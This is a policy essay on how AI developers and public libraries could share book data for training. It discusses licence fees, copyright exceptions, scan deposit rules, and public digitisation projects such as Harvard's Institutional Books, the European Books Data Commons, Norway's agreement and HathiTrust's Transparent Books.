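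A fee based on revenue would cost newcomers far less than a price per book. At 1 percent, a company with AI revenue of $10 billion would pay $100 million a year and the laboratory would pay nothing. At HarperCollins's price of $5,000 a book, the 800,000 copyrighted books would cost either of them $4 billion. Authors would be worse off under the revenue fee. If the whole $100 million went to those books, each would earn $125 a year, but the money would also have to cover newspapers, images and websites. Authors who object to AI on principle would also be unable to refuse the use of their books.

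Some laws allow copying for data analysis without a fee. Japan has done so since 2019, unless the copying would unreasonably harm the copyright owner. Singapore lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for computational analysis, and a contract can't remove that right. EU law gives research organisations a similar right for scientific research, and publishers can't opt out.

None of these rules would require the company to give the laboratory its scans. The laboratory would have permission to train on 800,000 books but no copies to train on. Singapore's law comes closest to helping, because it allows people to share their copies for joint research. The company could share its scans with the laboratory as a research partner, but it could also decline.

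In the United States, a compulsory licence might make matters worse. Under the *Bartz* ruling, a developer that has bought books can train on them without paying more, so a new fee would raise costs unless the law exempted universities. The licence makes more sense where courts or lawmakers decide that training needs permission.

Tighter copyright could also protect companies that have already trained their models. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, warned in March 2026 that a Senate Republican proposal might exempt existing models, "locking in an oligopoly that would control all future AI" (S&P Global, *Senate Republican AI proposal at odds with White House on copyright, liability*, 2026). In the invented case, the company's model has already learned from all million books. If, from next year, training on copyrighted books required permission but existing models could stay in use,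 the laboratory could train only on the 200,000 public-domain books and whatever it could license.

Lemley added that even the existing models would be hard to improve, because their makers would be limited to a small and unrepresentative set of public-domain works. That would slow the leaders, but unlike newcomers, they could afford licences, keep improving their old models with reinforcement learning, or use those models' answers to train new ones.

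Lawmakers could avoid the problem by applying a new rule to existing models as well. Developers can't reliably remove books from a trained model, so they would have to pay for past training or, in the extreme case, withdraw the model. Payment is much more realistic. If a revenue fee covered every model on the market, regardless of when it was trained, the older companies would have no special advantage.

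### Handing over the files

The laboratory gets the text itself only if someone makes the company release it. No legislature appears to have received a bill that would require AI developers to give copies of their scanned books to a public library.

Publishers deposit new books with national libraries, and Google gave its partner libraries copies of its scans. An AI developer could likewise send its scans to a public library as it made them, and the library could keep the files closed for a few years before opening them. Immediate deposit matters because a company that didn't have to release its files for five years might delete them before then.

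What the laboratory could do with the books would depend on copyright. Once the files were open, it could download the 200,000 public-domain books, put them online and train on them. It could not put the other 800,000 online. The library could let the laboratory's researchers search those books or run programs on them without taking copies away, as HathiTrust already does for some scholars. Training a model inside the library would be harder, because the library would need suitable chips and would have to decide whether the laboratory could take away weights that might have memorised parts of a book. To get the whole collection, the laboratory would also need one of the licences or exceptions described above, which would allow the library to hand over the files.

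Authors might reasonably object that storing a second copy at another institution makes leaks more likely. *Bartz* wouldn't protect a company that deposited its scans, since the judge approved Anthropic's scans partly because Anthropic didn't share them. A deposit law would therefore need its own copyright exception for making and storing the copy.

The government might also have to pay companies for their data. In 2023 an American appeals court ruled that the government had taken property without compensation when it demanded free copies of books from Valancourt Books, a small publisher. An AI company could make much the same argument about its scans, and would add that its selection of titles is a trade secret. That claim is more serious here than in California, because a library that received every file would know exactly which titles the company had chosen. Keeping the collection closed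 for some years would protect most of the secret's value.

How long the library should wait depends on how much exclusive use a company needs to make scanning worthwhile. Suppose scanning the million books costs a company $15 million, and the scans are worth $12 million a year to it while no rival has them and $2 million a year once rivals do.

| Rule | Company's gain over five years if it scans | Its gain if it waits for another company to scan |
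|---|---|---|
| Immediate release | 5 × $2m − $15m = −$5m | 5 × $2m = $10m |
| Release after two years | 2 × $12m + 3 × $2m − $15m = $15m | 3 × $2m = $6m |

If companies must release their scans immediately, every company waits and nobody scans. A two-year delay is enough to make scanning the better choice. These numbers are invented. A collection of rare books that cost $60 million would need a longer delay or some public money. The Bell decree doesn't help much in setting the delay, because it covered only existing patents.

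Governments could avoid the problem by paying. If a public library paid $7.5 million, half of the company's $15 million cost, for a copy with an early release date, the company would spend less than it planned. Because the sale would be voluntary, it would also avoid the constitutional objection. But a company that expected exclusive use to be worth $10 million a year would not accept that price, and the library would have to offer more or wait.

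Some training data should never go to a public library. If a law covered a company's entire corpus, the company would have to hand over users' chats, stolen passwords that turned up on websites, and perhaps data on what makes a virus more contagious. Limiting the law to published books would avoid nearly all of this. A few old technical books may contain dangerous instructions, and machine-readable copies are easier to search than paper, so the library might withhold some titles, but that decision should be the library's rather than the company's.

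The largest rivals could still gain much from the release. Suppose another leading developer has already scanned 700,000 of the same titles. It would receive 300,000 new books and could train on them within weeks, using more chips than the laboratory will ever own. The laboratory would receive a million new books but might have only enough computing power to train a small model on them. Lawmakers could charge large companies for access, as the Commission allows Google to charge some very large recipients, and spend the money on more scanning. But lawmakers could not easily stop those companies from using the public-domain files, because anyone who downloaded the files could pass them on.

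That would be a poor reason to keep the files closed. The other developer could buy the missing 300,000 books anyway for a few million dollars, wherever dealers still had copies, but the historians who work with the laboratory couldn't afford to.

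## Could public digitisation create an open alternative?

Libraries can also open their own collections, which doesn't require any company to hand over its files. The laboratory in the earlier example wanted a million books, and since 2025 it could have downloaded almost that many from Harvard for free.

### Harvard's million books

Google scanned these books for its library project and kept its own copies. The Institutional Data Initiative, a group at Harvard Law School's library, retrieved Harvard's copies from Google's servers and used HathiTrust's records to pick out books with no known copyright in the United States. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025) describes the 983,004 volumes the group released. They contain 242 billion tokens, about 1.6 percent of the number Meta used to train Llama 3. English makes up 44 percent of the text, and German and French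 another 31 percent. At least 60 percent of Harvard's scanned volumes date from 1820 to 1920, and about a third have no usable date.

Developers soon trained models on the books. *Institutional Books — Enriched Text* (Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2026) mentions TypewriterLM, which was trained only on English text published before 1913, 97.7 percent of it from Harvard. Another "vintage" model, talkie-1930, was trained on text up to the end of 1930. The developers of K2-V2, a general reasoning model, used the books as examples of long documents. None of these models comes from a leading AI company, which suggests that smaller developers wanted old books but previously had no way to get them.

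The release isn't fully open, even though copyright in the books has expired. The early-access terms on the Institutional Data Initiative's download page for *Institutional Books 1.0* allow only noncommercial use and forbid sharing the files. A company that wants to train a model on them has to contact the group first. Users must also provide their contact details, which Cargnelutti and colleagues want so they can involve users in the dataset's early use. These terms are much less restrictive than a 15-year embargo, but a start-up still needs the group's consent to use the books.

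### The main projects

| Project | Size | Languages | Legal basis | Who may use it | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional Books (Harvard) | 983,004 books | About 250, with English the largest | Public domain in the US | Noncommercial users; companies must ask | Out since 2025; cleaned version in August 2026 |
| European Books Data Commons | Up to 3 million books | Dozens of European languages | Public domain | Anyone | Feasibility study in July 2026; pilot to follow |
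| Public Interest Corpus, now Transparent Books | HathiTrust's 19 million volumes | Many, but weighted towards English | Public domain and fair use | Academic and other noncommercial users | Five-year grant in August 2026 |
| Norway's national models | Newspapers, with books to follow | Norwegian and Sami | Licence with payment | The library trains; the public gets the models | Newspaper agreement in December 2025 |
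| EU Data Union Strategy | 30 million cultural objects | Languages of the EU | Depends on the object | AI developers | Target for the second half of 2026 |

The numbers in the second column measure different things. If HathiTrust's volumes are as long on average as Harvard's, they contain about 4.7 trillion tokens, almost a third as many as the Llama 3 corpus, although many of the volumes are duplicates.

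The European Union's figure is the hardest to interpret. On its *Data Union* page, the European Commission promises 30 million digitised cultural objects for AI training, and an object can be a photograph or a painting as well as a book. Three million books would be a tenth of the target but might contain most of its text. The deadline is also unclear. GÉANT's *The EU Digital Package and what it could mean* (2025) puts it in the third quarter of 2026, while Luxinnovation's *Policy Watch* puts it in the fourth. In July 2026 Open Future wrote that the infrastructure for meeting the target was still missing, and offered its own plan to cover the books.

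### The European plan, step by step

The plan grew out of the controversy over the pirated books in Books3. Creative Commons' *Towards a Books Data Commons for AI Training* (2024) examined what lawful collection could replace Books3. Open Future then worked out a European version with the Dutch national library and Europeana, a foundation that brings together digitised collections across Europe. Open Future's *European Books Data Commons feasibility study* (2026) divides the core work into three stages: collecting page images from libraries, processing them into clean text, and publishing the results.

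Libraries first supply images of the pages. Most of these images are on Google's servers, and each library has to request its own copies through an export system called GRIN. Harvard's group needed at least 15 days to download its million volumes and never received about 71,000 of the items on Google's list, possibly because nobody had scanned them. Open Future expects downloading the full European collection to take months, so it plans to keep the page images permanently to avoid having to request them from Google again.

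A program then converts the images to text again. Google did this years ago with older software, which copes badly with worn type and narrow columns. Boston Public Library, which has released 1.47 million old newspaper pages with the Harvard group, gives an example from a 1910 funeral notice. The old software read the name of the dead woman's sister-in-law as "Mrs. Clifford a eyo", while the new software read "Mrs. Clifford Prevost". Someone tracing the family by searching for "Prevost" would miss the notice in the old text.

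Newer text-recognition programs are language models. When older software can't read a smudged name, it produces obvious nonsense, but a language model may produce a plausible but wrong name. The pilot will compare old and new methods on the same books. Keeping the page images also lets readers check doubtful words.

The text then needs cleaning. The plan calls for removing duplicate volumes, identifying languages and sorting the books by subject. These choices affect what a model can learn, as the Harvard group found when developers began using its books. Standard cleaning programs are designed for web pages, and many discard everything that isn't in English, which would remove half of Harvard's collection. They may also strip out footnotes and indexes. Lowry-Duda and colleagues therefore label most such material instead of deleting it, so that a developer can keep only the English prose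 and a historian can also keep the title pages and the index.

Finally, Open Future would publish the text in versions that people can download in full, divided by language and period. Each version would have a permanent identifier, so researchers could specify exactly which text a model was trained on. Anyone could use the files for any purpose. Open Future might later add online reading of single books and release some collections with conditions attached.

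The timetable looks optimistic. Under it, the libraries would form a coalition and start a pilot with 50,000 books by September 2026, then publish the first full datasets in mid-2027. But in July, Open Future's *A feasibility study for a European Books Data Commons* (2026) still listed inviting libraries to join the pilot as the next step. According to the study, agreement among the libraries is a bigger risk to the schedule than the technology. The size of the collection also depends on Google shortening its embargoes, or on waiting for them to end.

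### What it would cost

Text recognition costs about €0.002 a page, so for the full collection

3,000,000 volumes × 300 pages × €0.002 = €1.8 million

Open Future's own estimate ranges from €241,000 to €2.36 million, depending on the program and the chips. If books average 367 pages, as Harvard's scanned volumes do, the calculation gives €2.2 million, which is still within that range.

The service would then cost well under €1 million a year, including four or five staff and up to €90,000 for storage. Even at the top of both ranges, the first five years would cost less than €7.4 million, or under €2.50 a volume. The Washington Post reported that Anthropic spent tens of millions of dollars on its scans.

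Open Future hopes that the EU's AI factories, which are publicly supported computing centres for AI developers, will do the text recognition almost free in return for access to the resulting datasets. This is an odd exchange, since everyone else would get the same datasets free. A centre might still agree because its job is to support European AI, but the libraries can't rely on this. The annual cost is a more serious problem because it continues indefinitely and nobody has yet agreed to pay it.

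This budget covers only books that libraries have already scanned. Scanning a new book without cutting it up costs about $16, according to Nagaraj and Reimers, the economists who studied Google's work at Harvard. That is more than twenty times the €0.60 that text recognition costs for a 300-page book. At $16 each, scanning a million more books would cost $16 million.

The real price would probably be higher. Google spread the cost of its equipment over millions of books, wages have risen since, and libraries had to pay their own staff to fetch and catalogue the volumes. If a public project paid $50 a book instead, a million books would cost $50 million.

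Governments could afford that. Rescanning all 4.5 million of Google's European volumes would cost $225 million at $50 a book. The European Commission's *Data Union Strategy* (2025) reports that the EU invested €336 million between 2021 and 2024 in 14 "data spaces", shared systems for exchanging data in fields such as health and energy. Public money could therefore have bought a second set of scans, free of any embargo, but now that the first embargoes are ending, it would be better spent on books that nobody has scanned.

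### Old books and old language

Three million volumes with the same average length as Harvard's would contain about 740 billion tokens. Adding them would enlarge the Llama 3 corpus by 5 percent. By the scaling formula, that would cut the part of the model's error that comes from too little data by about 1.3 percent. This assumes that a page from 1870 is as useful for training as a page from today, which is doubtful.

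Libraries with experience of AI training told Open Future that older language can make a model worse. A German book from the 1880s spells the word for door "Thür" instead of "Tür", and a model trained on too many such books may pick up their spelling and their long, formal sentences. The content can also mislead, as in a medical handbook from 1890, which was written before antibiotics. Cargnelutti and colleagues warn that some of Harvard's books may contain racist language and colonial attitudes.

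Open Future therefore argues only that old books contain useful information and help most in languages with little other text. This is a more modest and better case than claiming that old books are the best training text. A developer can limit the damage by keeping old books to a small share of the corpus, or by marking each text with its date so that the model can learn which claims are old. It could also have a model rewrite the useful parts in modern language, though this may introduce errors.

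The European collection could make a big difference for a language like Dutch. Harvard's books contain about 3 billion tokens of Dutch. The Dutch national library promised Google at least 160,000 volumes. If half of their text is in Dutch and they are as long as Harvard's, they hold about 20 billion Dutch tokens, or 17 billion more than Harvard's books. That difference would matter to a small team building a Dutch model, though an English-language developer would hardly notice it.

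This text would not include the 1983 monograph on the pumping station. Dutch copyright lasts for 70 years after the author's death, so if the author died in 2000, the book will enter the public domain in 2071. Most library books are also still in copyright. Only about one million of the first seven million books Google scanned were out of copyright. A public-domain collection therefore leaves out most of what people wrote in the twentieth century, including nearly all modern science and engineering.

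### Norway pays for its newspapers

Norway has found a way to use newer works. After its National Library experimented with copyrighted texts, the government reached an agreement in December 2025 through Kopinor, which collects fees for authors and publishers. The library can now train models on newspaper articles that are at least a year old and release the models to the public, and the newspapers receive payment.

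According to Kopinor's *Trening av norske språkmodeller* (2026), the purpose is to give public bodies and private companies an open foundation for services that suit Norwegian language and culture. Kopinor's *Årsmelding 2025* (2026) reports that Kopinor and the library have also agreed on the terms for using books.

Norway is releasing the models but not the texts they were trained on. A Norwegian start-up can build on a model trained on the whole national press without negotiating with any newspapers, but it can't train its own model on the articles, choose a different mix of texts or check what the library left out. The models are released under a common open-source licence with some added restrictions on use.

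An older Norwegian agreement also helps readers check a model's answers. According to Kopinor's *National Library* page, anyone with a Norwegian internet address can read digitised Norwegian books published up to 2005, and the authors and publishers are paid. If the pumping-station monograph had been Norwegian, a reader in Bergen could ask a model who designed the station and then check the answer in the book. A reader in Copenhagen could not open the book, and neither reader could normally download it.

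Norway's approach may be hard to copy. The country has few publishers, one organisation that can bargain for most of them, and a national library that had already scanned almost everything. A larger country would have to bring together many more rights holders and pay them more.

### The American plan for controlled access

American libraries want to rely on fair use instead of a licence. The Public Interest Corpus began with a $350,000 planning grant from the Mellon Foundation, an American charity, according to Northeastern University Library's *Mellon Foundation Awards $350,000 Grant*. Authors Alliance, which led the project with Northeastern's library, recommended in April 2026 that an existing library service should run the corpus. In August the foundation gave HathiTrust $5 million over five years to run it, under the name Transparent Books. HathiTrust will look after the books, Northeastern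 will build the search and analysis tools, and Authors Alliance will work out principles for their use (Authors Alliance, 2026).

Academic researchers could analyse the collection in bulk and train specialised models on it. Students and other readers would mainly use it to find books. Cohen (2026), in *A Framework for Books and AI in the Public Interest*, adds that someone might want to work with ten or a hundred books for a course or a thesis, which is hard to do with either a library catalogue or a download of the whole collection. The collection would need a secure system that checks users' identities and discourages copyright infringement.

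The limit to noncommercial use follows from the law. American courts have repeatedly allowed computers to analyse whole texts, for instance to detect plagiarism or search inside books, and the *Bartz* ruling extended this to AI training. But in 2025 a judge decided against Ross Intelligence, which had trained a legal research tool on material from a competitor, Thomson Reuters. A library that supplied copyrighted books to start-ups would face a much larger risk of that kind of case than one that served only noncommercial researchers.

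The grant is small for the task. At €0.60 a volume, reading all 19 million volumes again would cost €11.4 million, more than twice the whole grant. The cheapest program that Open Future priced would reduce the cost to about €1.5 million, which is still a large part of the grant. HathiTrust will also stop funding its research centre by the end of 2026, according to its *HTRC Transition FAQ*. Some of the centre's services will continue in another form, but scholars may have a worse service for a while before they get a better one.

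### Should everyone have access?

The case for openly releasing public-domain books is strong. Libraries don't need anyone's permission, and restrictions are difficult to enforce. A library can make users register and sign a promise not to use the text commercially, but once they have the files, it can't reliably stop them from passing copies on. To prevent that, it would have to keep the files on its own computers and let people work only there, which Open Future considers too expensive for the few libraries that want it. Open release may also reduce the scraping that already strains libraries' websites, because a company that can download the whole collection has less reason to copy it page by page.

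Some libraries understandably still want to charge companies or keep them out. Taxpayers bought and stored these books for centuries, and a rich company could use them without giving anything back. But a ban on commercial use, though meant to restrain the largest companies, would hurt start-ups most. Google already has its scans, and Anthropic and Meta can afford to buy and scan their own books, but a start-up with ten employees can't.

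Copyrighted books are different because the realistic alternative to controlled access is no access. Authors may accept a library that lets scholars count words or train a small research model, but object strongly to one that publishes their novels as files. Controlled access also lets the library remove a book if the copyright holder complains. But if a researcher publishes a model trained inside the system, companies could use the model even though they could never have used the books. Forbidding publication would prevent this, but make the research much less useful to everyone else.

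HathiTrust could combine the two approaches by releasing its public-domain books openly and restricting access to the rest. Its contracts with Google may not allow that yet. Harvard was able to publish books from its own collection partly because Google allowed it.

### What the largest companies would gain

The leading AI companies can use an open collection too. Microsoft and OpenAI both funded Harvard's work without conditions, and any release that helps a small Dutch laboratory will also improve ChatGPT's Dutch. Public digitisation gives every developer more training data, but each company keeps the data that only it holds.

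In the earlier example, one company alone held 20 percent of all documents, so a fact that appeared in only one document had a one in five chance of being unavailable to its rivals. If libraries scanned and released copies of half of those private documents, the chance would fall to one in ten. The company would keep all its documents but lose half of its advantage in rare facts.

Public digitisation would shrink some companies' advantages more than others, depending on what they already have. Google has held its library scans for up to two decades, so releasing them would give Google nothing new but would give every competitor millions of books. Anthropic would lose less, because most of the books it bought were fairly modern English fiction, which libraries can't release. Scanning also wouldn't produce the search records, chats and expert-written problems that companies collect for themselves.

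Some proposals for public data banks cover more than books. Mistral, a French AI company, has asked the EU to set up a central archive of public-domain works that would include art, historical records and scientific data, with no restrictions on access. Mistral would benefit, but so would its smaller competitors. The European Commission also plans "data labs", which would help companies pool their private data, remove personal details and use the result for training.

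Joining the data labs would be voluntary, and companies have little reason to share data that gives them an edge over competitors. The labs will probably attract data that several firms need and none can profit from alone, such as records of rare machine faults. This data could be valuable, but the labs won't make Google's search logs public. The Protein Data Bank works better because scientists want credit for their structures and journals require them to deposit the data before publishing.

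One advantage of a public programme over the companies is that it can choose books for their rarity instead of their price. A library could begin by scanning books that survive in only a few copies, in languages that few developers care about, and then return the books to the shelf. At $50 each, digitising 100,000 such books would cost $5 million, as much as the whole grant for Transparent Books.
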